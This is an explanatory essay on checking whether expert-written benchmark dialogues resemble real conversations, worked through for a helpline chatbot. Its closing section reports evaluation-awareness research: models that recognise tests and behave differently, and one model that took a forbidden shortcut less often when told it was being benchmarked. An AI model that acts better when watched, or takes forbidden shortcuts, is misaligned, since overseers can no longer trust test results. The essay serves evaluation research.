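| Nearest-neighbour distance | How far a chunk is from the closest chunk in the other set | 0.404 to 0.486 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Similarity within each set and between the sets | 0.017 to 0.024 |
| Fréchet distance | The centre and spread of each cloud | 0.056 to 0.076 |

The maximum mean discrepancy uses a function k, which is 1 for identical chunks and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Its square is:

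average k(real, real) + average k(written, written) − 2 × average k(real, written)

If both sets come from the same distribution, a real chunk is on average as similar to a written chunk as to another real chunk, and the result is close to zero.

Vowels and colleagues conclude that the simulated patients are realistic, but the numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. They could have split the 50 real conversations into two groups of 25 and measured the distance between the groups. A score of 0.02 for simulated patients would be excellent if the two real groups were also 0.02 apart, but poor if they were only 0.002 apart.

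The reference set is also small. A type of caller who makes up 2% of use has a 36% chance of not appearing in 50 random conversations. Cutting the text into 1,658 chunks doesn't help, because the chunks still come from only 50 conversations. Of the 50 conversations generated with each patient model for this check, only the ten designed to have no risk had a suitable real counterpart, because the reference set excludes users at risk.

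Splitting dialogues into short chunks discards the order of the conversation, so a patient who reveals everything in the first message could produce almost the same cloud as one who reveals it over 20 turns.

The direction of measurement also matters when researchers use nearest neighbours. Measuring from each written dialogue to the closest log shows whether the written dialogues resemble something real, but 200 copies of one log would get a perfect score. To find what is missing, researchers can measure from each log to the closest written dialogue. If the counsellors wrote no dialogues about someone worried about a friend, logs of such conversations would be far from every written dialogue. The charity should measure in both directions and read the logs furthest from the benchmark.

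### Training a classifier to tell them apart

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort items into categories. To test resemblance, researchers train one on some of the real and expert-written dialogues and test it on the rest. If there are equal numbers of each and the classifier is right only half the time, it has found no usable difference.

Meshi and colleagues trained a classifier, a small Gemini model, to tell human shoppers from simulated ones. They used 4,146 conversations in which 897 people shopped for clothes with a chatbot, and 3,549 conversations with simulated shoppers. One simulator followed written instructions, another was also given examples of similar real conversations, and a third had been trained on the human shoppers' messages. The classifier was right 57% of the time before training and 99% afterwards. It also gave each conversation a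 human-likeness score, its estimated probability that the shopper was human, which averaged 0.004 for the simulated conversations.

Much of the difference was in word choice. A much simpler classifier that used only single words and word pairs was right 92% of the time. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in a summary of the study for Google Research also titled *ConvApparel*, attribute the remaining flaws of even the best simulator to perfect grammar and predictable turn-taking.

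High accuracy shows that the collections differ, but the cause may be trivial, such as formatting. A classifier also picks up differences in the share of crises. Suppose the charity trained one on equal numbers of logs and benchmark dialogues. A rule that labelled every crisis "written" and everything else "real" would be right for half of the written dialogues and 98% of the logs, or 74% overall, without detecting anything wrong with the writing. To test the writing, the charity should train and test on crises alone, then on other conversations alone. The test dialogues should come from different counsellors than the training dialogues, as they should when training the chatbot.

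If a simple word-based classifier can tell the counsellors' dialogues from real ones, the charity can show the counsellors the words it relies on most. Once they have revised the dialogues, the charity will need to train a new classifier. Meshi and colleagues trained a classifier whose only simulated examples came from the simulator that followed instructions. It detected all of that simulator's conversations but classified 96% of the trained simulator's conversations as human. A high human-likeness score can therefore mean that the dialogues have flaws the classifier wasn't trained to detect.

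### Changing the chatbot

Simulated conversations can match real ones simply because both involve the same chatbot. To test for this, Meshi and colleagues secretly sent about a fifth of their shopping tasks to an unhelpful version of the chatbot. It subtly misunderstood requests, asked tangential questions, offered irrelevant fun facts and used a deliberately worse product search. Shoppers who got this version reported frustration more often (0.16 compared with 0.06 for the helpful version) and satisfaction less often (0.23 compared with 0.38).

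The researchers then tested simulators that had learned only from conversations with the helpful chatbot by having them talk to the unhelpful one. The simulator that only followed instructions stayed unnaturally polite and patient. The two that had learned from human conversations became more frustrated and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. They were also closer to people on most of the 11 features measured, although the number of turns still differed clearly.

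This test covers only one kind of bad chatbot, but written dialogues can have the same problem it exposes. A counsellor who writes both sides of a conversation may make the chatbot's earlier replies sensible, so the caller never has to respond to a bad one. The charity could look for logs in which the chatbot misunderstood someone, note how callers reacted, and check whether the benchmark contains similar exchanges.

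### How much two real samples differ

No two samples of real conversations are identical, so every distance needs a baseline. Meshi and colleagues compared two random groups of 300 human conversations, both with the helpful chatbot. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the shares of each set that fall at or below any given value. It ranges from 0 to 1:

| Feature | Two human groups | Instructions only | With examples | Trained on human messages |
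|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Number of user words | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The baseline for each measure is the gap that chance produced between two groups of people. The gap of 0.18 for accepting a recommendation is nearly twice its baseline, while the gap of 0.62 in the number of turns is about 19 times its baseline.

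In *ThreadBench*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check on 9,817 Reddit discussion threads. The method can also be applied to chatbot conversations. They measured 12 features of each thread, such as how often commenters reuse each other's phrases, tell personal stories or disagree. For each of eight subject areas, they drew two random samples of 150 real threads and compared them with two significance tests, repeating this 200 times. A feature passed if neither test found a significant difference, which happened 94.3% of the time.

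Requiring a perfect score would be too strict, because if the 12 features were independent, a fresh sample of real threads would pass all of them only about half the time. Passing also does not prove that two distributions are identical, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

The study also shows that judging threads one at a time can miss differences between whole collections. Two existing simulators, OASIS and SynthPAI, passed on between 0% and 17% of the features. Yet when 436 people compared simulated threads with real ones on the same post, they failed to distinguish the two in 61% of pairs for OASIS and 59% for SynthPAI. For example, 46% of comments in real threads reply to another comment, while none do in OASIS threads. Some real threads also have no such replies, so a single OASIS thread can look normal even though the collection does not.

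The researchers' own simulator passed the tests on 58% to 100% of the features when it used either of two newer models, and judges failed to distinguish its threads from real ones in 79% of pairs. But it wrote up to three drafts of each thread and combined the parts that best matched target values for thread-level features. With GPT-5.4-mini, it passed on 33% to 58% of the features when it wrote one draft and 67% to 92% when it chose among three. Selecting text for its scores makes those scores weaker evidence of overall realism. If the charity gives its counsellors targets for message length and emotion, it should keep some other features secret from them and use those for the final check.

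The charity can build its own baseline by repeatedly drawing two random sets of 200 logs and measuring the distance between them. The sets need to be the same size as the benchmark because small samples differ more from each other than large ones. Crises make up 2% of the logs, so two such sets would rarely differ by more than 3 percentage points in their share of crises. The benchmark's 48-point difference therefore could not be due to chance.

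### Faults that each method misses

Comparing collections cannot replace reading. Suppose someone swapped callers' messages at random among the helpline's logs. Message lengths, emotions and vocabulary would all stay the same across the set, and so would embeddings of short chunks. Every conversation would be nonsense, which any counsellor would notice at once. The methods differ in this way for other faults too:

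| Fault in the written dialogues | Reading one at a time | Comparing chosen features | Comparing embeddings | Training a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far too many crises | Misses it | Finds it if someone counts subjects | Usually finds it | Finds it |
| A common type of caller is missing | Misses it | Finds it if that type has a category | Finds it when measuring from the logs | May find it, without naming the cause |
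| Many callers use the same unusual phrase | Often misses it | Finds it if someone counts repeated phrases | May miss it | Finds it |
| One caller mentions a service that closed years ago | Finds it | Misses it | Misses it | Usually misses it |
| Callers' messages do not fit the replies before them | Finds it | Usually misses it | Misses it with short chunks | Finds it only if it uses the order of messages |

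Counting messages is also easier than training a classifier. Once the charity has permission to use its logs, a program can count the messages in all of them within minutes. A classifier needs many examples of both written and real conversations, and 100 written crises may be too few to train a good one. It therefore makes sense to count first, then read the dialogues and logs with unusual counts.

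### Public chat logs as a reference set

Researchers without access to private logs often use WildChat or LMSYS-1M, which contain real conversations, but from particular people using particular chatbots. Liu and colleagues caution that these collections may not represent how people use chatbots now. Most of the WildChat conversations that Ivey and colleagues used were with GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than current ones. People may now ask for harder things and spend less time correcting the chatbot's mistakes.

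Differences in chatbot quality can also distort a comparison. In realsim, the simulated users all talked to GPT-4o-mini, while the real users had talked to whichever model was available at the time. Some of the simulated users' extra praise could therefore be a response to better answers. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of customer chats by connecting simulated customers to the same assistant that had served the real ones.

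Researchers also filter the logs. Liu and colleagues kept only English conversations with several turns on one task, left out WildChat conversations labelled toxic, and chose subjects common enough to form large groups. These choices suit a study of long, task-focused conversations, but most WildChat conversations end within three turns, counting both sides. The conversations in a benchmark that matched realsim's reference set would therefore be much too long to represent WildChat as a whole. The filters might also remove angry or abusive users, whom a helpline has to handle.

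Public logs can end up in training data too. UserLM was trained on WildChat, and a general-purpose model may have been trained on the same conversations, so a simulated user could match the reference set partly because its model memorized it. The charity can avoid this by using logs that have never left its own systems.

The largest problem for the helpline is that people using a general chatbot for a résumé or a poem are in a different situation from its callers. Public logs could show that the callers in the counsellors' dialogues write in unusually complete sentences, but not how often a real caller hints at a plan before stating it. Liu and colleagues recommend that developers instead use more recent logs from their own setting if they have them. The charity's staff could run the comparison internally and publish only the totals, after checking that no category is small enough to identify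 a caller.

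## Whether resemblance changes what a benchmark measures

A dialogue can look invented and still give the right score. If judges recognise a written caller by its semicolons but the chatbot gives the same replies without them, the semicolons don't affect the score. Conversely, a written caller might convince every judge but state a suicide plan more plainly than most real callers do, so the benchmark would make the chatbot look better than it is.

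Researchers can test whether resemblance changes what a benchmark measures by running the same chatbots on expert-written and real dialogues and comparing the results. They cannot determine this from judgments of how realistic the dialogues are.

### Comparing scores and rankings

Suppose three versions of the chatbot detect 90%, 85% and 80% of the at-risk callers in the expert-written dialogues. In logs of real conversations, they might detect 75%, 70% and 65% of at-risk callers. The benchmark would be too easy, but it would still identify the best version. If the versions instead detected 70%, 78% and 65% in the logs, the charity would have launched the second-best version because it scored highest on the benchmark. With only three versions, though, the two rankings could easily match by chance.

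Logs and written dialogues can also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the writing. A tester can isolate the effect of the writing by rewording each dialogue without changing its facts, then running the chatbot on both versions. Having a counsellor rewrite a log as a benchmark dialogue is better than making a written dialogue messier, because one version of each pair is then real.

Language models often give different answers to the same text, so the charity also needs to run each dialogue more than once. If the chatbot changes its decision on 6 of 100 dialogues when the text stays the same, 7 changes after rewriting are no evidence that the wording matters.

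The direction of the changes also matters. Suppose the chatbot gets 12 callers right only in the original wording and 4 others right only in the rewritten wording, so its score falls by 8 points. If rewriting had no effect, each of those 16 changes would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least this uneven would still occur about 8% of the time, so an 8-point drop on 100 pairs could be due to chance.

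Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, ran a comparison that the charity could copy. They ran identical test items on seven systems, five times through the programming interface (API) that developers use and five times through the public chat website. Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. Two runs of the same item were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% through the website.

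They also calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the systems in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. It averaged 0.52 across nine benchmarks, but was 0.11 on a general-knowledge test where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, and 0.96 on a test where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%. Systems with similar scores can easily swap places, so the charity should check how often its versions change order between repeated runs before attributing a change to the dialogues.

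### The Spoken Dialog Challenge

The Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010 tested the same automated telephone systems on both test callers and real callers. Research teams built the systems for Let's Go, Pittsburgh's bus information phone line, where an earlier study had found that recruited callers behave differently from the public. *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, by Black, Burger and colleagues, describes what happened when three of these systems went from a controlled test to live use.

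In the controlled test, the callers were mainly speech researchers from around the world. A web page gave each of them eight travel scenarios, mostly in pictures, and they called every system twice. Later, each system answered the public's calls for 14 days in July and August. A call counted as complete if the system gave a correct timetable or correctly said there was no suitable bus. The word error rate measures the speech recogniser's mistakes relative to the number of words spoken.

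| System | Completed, researchers | Completed, live callers | Word error rate, researchers | Word error rate, live callers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYS1 | 64.9% | 60.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| SYS3 | 89.4% | 64.6% | 27.9% | 42.5% |
| SYS4 | 74.6% | 71.9% | 27.5% | 35.7% |

SYS3 performed best in the controlled test with researchers, but SYS4 performed best in live use with the public. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since each lead was about 2.5 times its uncertainty, going by the published standard errors. Only SYS3's completion rate fell by clearly more than chance could explain.

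Black and colleagues attribute much of the variation in live results to speech recognition. SYS3's error rate rose by about 15 points, compared with 8 for SYS4. They suggest that SYS4's rate rose less because it asked for one detail at a time, which probably led callers to give answers that were easier to recognise. The researchers may have needed less of this guidance.

In about 18% of live calls, SYS3 wrongly said that there was no suitable bus or that the system did not cover the route. It never made either error in researchers' calls. It gave no information in 14% of live calls, compared with 1% of researchers' calls.

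Simple measures of resemblance would not have predicted a drop this large. Researchers' calls to SYS3 averaged 10.3 turns and 2.7 words per turn, while live calls averaged 9.6 turns and 2.2 words per turn. The recordings differed in ways these counts don't measure, such as background noise.

The callers, their surroundings and their reasons for calling all changed at once, so the challenge cannot show which of them mattered most. The helpline's callers type, so speech recognition errors are not a concern. But a similar problem could arise if one version of the chatbot waits for callers to explain themselves and another asks short questions. If callers in the expert-written dialogues volunteer everything, the benchmark would not show the advantage of asking.

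### Noisier patients in VeriSim

*VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a patient's way of talking affects language models that act as doctors. Llama-3.1-70B played the patients in 300 cases, some synthetic and some from a real emergency department's records. The doctor model questioned each patient and then gave a diagnosis.

Each case had a clean version, in which the patient answered clearly, and a noisy one. Noisy patients had two of six difficulties, including poor memory, limited medical vocabulary, anxiety and a tendency to ramble. A patient with poor memory might say that the pain started "maybe last week" instead of giving the day. The simulator checked each reply against the patient's record and rewrote any reply that contained an invented medical fact.

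| Doctor model | Correct diagnoses, clean | Correct diagnoses, noisy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 84.5% | 69.2% | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.1% | 65.5% | 16.6 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 79.2% | 63.1% | 16.1 |
| Meditron-70B | 78.4% | 62.8% | 15.6 |
| BioMistral-7B | 64.2% | 41.8% | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.8% | 40.2% | 21.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.0% | 33.5% | 24.5 |

Every model did much worse with noisy patients, but their ranking stayed the same. A hospital could therefore have used the clean patients to choose the best of these models, but it could have been badly misled about how often the model would be wrong. Qwen's error rate, for example, was 15.5% with clean patients and 30.8% with noisy ones. Some of the ranking's stability was luck, because OpenBioLLM stayed ahead of Meditron by only about one case in 300.

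These drops do not measure the gap between a benchmark and real patients, because a language model played both kinds of patient and the researchers chose how severe the difficulties would be. If real patients are usually clearer than the noisy ones, the clean scores are closer to real-world accuracy than the table suggests. A physician and a nurse rated the simulated conversations 4.05 out of 5 for realism on average, but they had no real consultations for comparison. The seven doctor models date from 2023 and 2024, and the larger ones lost less accuracy than the smaller ones, so current models may lose less.

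Besides changing the wording, the noise left the doctor model with less evidence, because some patients withheld information. For example, some denied drinking alcohol until the doctor asked sympathetically. Mansouri and colleagues attribute 43.6% of the failed diagnoses to irrelevant talk that misled the model, 38.2% to everyday terms that it did not clarify, such as "sugar problems" for diabetes, and 18.2% to the model settling on a diagnosis too soon.

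### Rewritten chats in ProEvent

In *PROEVENT*, Li, Pan and Wang (2026) found that rewording had much less effect. Their benchmark tests whether an AI agent can keep someone's calendar up to date by reading their chat messages. A language model wrote the chats, following a plan of which events the people would arrange, move or cancel.

To check realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a message from ProEvent and one from another collection, and asked which was more likely to come from the real world. They matched the samples for length and punctuation. They also repeated each comparison with the order reversed, and accepted GPT-5.4's choice only if it was the same both times. GPT-5.4 could not reliably tell the two apart.

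This is weak evidence of realism. One of the two comparison collections, MultiWOZ, was written by crowd workers rather than collected from a deployed system, and the judge saw only single messages. The rule for accepting answers also makes the test easier to pass. If GPT-5.4 had always picked the first message, it would have contradicted itself every time the order changed, and the messages would have seemed indistinguishable.

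To test directly whether the style of the chats affects results, the researchers then rewrote the chats in 50 test cases by hand, keeping the intention of each message. The model's output changed in 6 cases. When they ran the original chats repeatedly, the output was inconsistent in 8. They conclude that the style of the synthetic chats matters less than the model's randomness.

This test is far more informative than the realism test because it has a baseline of repeated runs. Without that baseline, six changes out of 50 would look like an effect of the wording. But 50 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect. If the two counts are treated as separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 18 percentage points fewer changes after rewriting to 10 points more. The baseline may also be too high, since an output has more chances to change over several repeated runs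 than in a single comparison.

The number of changed outputs also doesn't show how much the score changed. Random changes tend to cancel out, with some answers going from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. But if all six rewritten cases went from right to wrong, accuracy on the 50 would fall by 12 points. The researchers wrote the new versions themselves, so the test shows that the results held up under their own rewording, which may still be unlike the way friends type to each other.

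### Which tasks tolerate unnatural wording

Wording matters most when the system has to infer something from it. In ProEvent, many messages give a time or place outright. "Dinner is at 7 on Friday" and "friday 7 for food?" lead to the same calendar entry, so somewhat stiff wording has little effect on what the benchmark measures.

Some messages in the same benchmark are difficult because of their wording. GPT-5.1 sometimes failed to update the guest list when a user wrote something like "invite the same people". Li and colleagues collected such cases and replaced the hints with direct instructions, for example by naming the guests. The share of necessary calendar changes that GPT-5.1 made rose from 56% to 76%. If the writers had spelled everything out from the start, the benchmark would not have revealed this weakness. For Qwen-3-32B, however, the share fell from 44% to 29%, so clearer wording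 does not always help.

Irrelevant messages made little difference when they were off-topic chat, but the models did worse when people discussed an event that did not involve the user or a plan that fell through. The agent could mistake these messages for something it should act on. A benchmark for this task can therefore leave out much of the small talk in real chats, but it needs to include plans that fall through.

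For the helpline, perfect spelling in the written dialogues is probably harmless if the chatbot understands misspelled messages equally well. It is a much bigger problem if a caller in the dialogues says "I am going to kill myself tonight" when most real callers would hint at it, because the chatbot has to be able to recognise hints.

The charity can test these guesses one at a time. It could add typical spelling mistakes to 50 dialogues and, separately, replace plain disclosures with hints taken from logs. If the hints lower the chatbot's score and the spelling mistakes don't, the counsellors should spend their time on how callers disclose a plan, even if judges complain more about the spelling.

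### Stress tests and rare dangers

Some benchmarks are unrepresentative on purpose. A stress test, such as the helpline's 100 at-risk dialogues, collects situations in which a system is likely to fail or a failure would be serious. If the chatbot misses 10 of the 100, the 95% interval for its miss rate is about 5% to 17%. A random sample of 200 logs would include only about four at-risk callers, and if the chatbot missed one of them, the interval would be about 5% to 70%.

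These dialogues can be atypical as long as their content is plausible. If a user mentions a suicide plan while asking about a tax form and the chatbot fails to respond to it, the failure shows a real weakness even if such conversations are very rare, provided that someone in danger could write this way. A failure on a dialogue that no real user would write, such as one that switches language after every word, would reveal little about the danger to real users.

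The chatbot's success on a stress test is reassuring only if the callers in the written dialogues are at least as hard to understand as real callers.

A stress test is a poor way to predict how often something will go wrong. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI compared two ways of predicting misbehaviour by new versions of ChatGPT. One used difficult prompts, which were real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. The other took a representative sample of recent conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply.

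The representative sample correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would become more or less common for 12 of the 13 types whose frequency changed by at least half after release. The difficult prompts did so for 7 of the 13, about the same as chance. Both methods used text from real users, so realistic wording did not make up for the selection of difficult cases. The representative sample also made large errors. One type of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as predicted, mainly because the simulation did not fully reproduce the conditions in which ChatGPT runs.

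Williams and colleagues still consider traditional tests crucial for stress-testing and for rare, serious risks. The charity likewise needs both the written crises, to test whether the chatbot can handle them, and a random sample of logs, to measure how often it raises false alarms.

### Models that recognise a test

A chatbot may detect that a dialogue is artificial even when people do not, and behave differently as a result. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, a simple statistical model used clues that most people missed, and a large language model might use such clues as well. A benchmark could therefore give a misleading score even if every counsellor mistook its dialogues for real ones.

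In 2025, Needham and colleagues had nine models classify 1,000 transcripts as tests or real use, which *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first systematic measurement of models' ability to tell the two apart. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall, and scores reached 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks.

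*EvalDetectBench*, co-written by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. Many of the test transcripts were short questions and answers, which may be easier to recognise than a counsellor's dialogue.

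The models also reacted to the style of the AI's replies. Conversations in which Claude had written the replies looked more like real use to every model tested. In written dialogues, the counsellor often writes the chatbot's earlier replies as well as the caller's messages, so those replies could reveal that the conversation is a test even if the caller is convincing.

A model that can identify a test when asked may never consider the question otherwise, so researchers also look inside models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models, and in all six, the classifiers separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. In its own checks of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic linked internal signs of recognising a test to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with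 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Two recent experiments suggest the effect can be large but hard to predict. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative.

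Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a different pattern at OpenAI, where six models handled safety problems less well in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, raising it if the stated purpose was correct and lowering it if it was wrong. This may partly explain the result for Fable 5.2, since the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

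The charity can run a similar experiment on its own chatbot. It could run 50 at-risk dialogues several times as they are, then again with an added line saying that the conversation tests whether the chatbot notices suicide risk. If the chatbot detects the risk in 80% of the dialogues without the line and 95% with it, its score could be too high whenever a dialogue gives away the purpose of the test. If the line makes no difference, the charity has less reason to worry that recognizing the test raises the chatbot's score.

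Real openings may also make a test harder for a model to recognise. When Williams and colleagues had models continue real conversations, the models showed signs of recognising a test about as often as in ordinary use, and much less often than in traditional tests. The charity could therefore keep the caller's real messages from the logs it is allowed to use, and have the new version of the chatbot write only the next reply.
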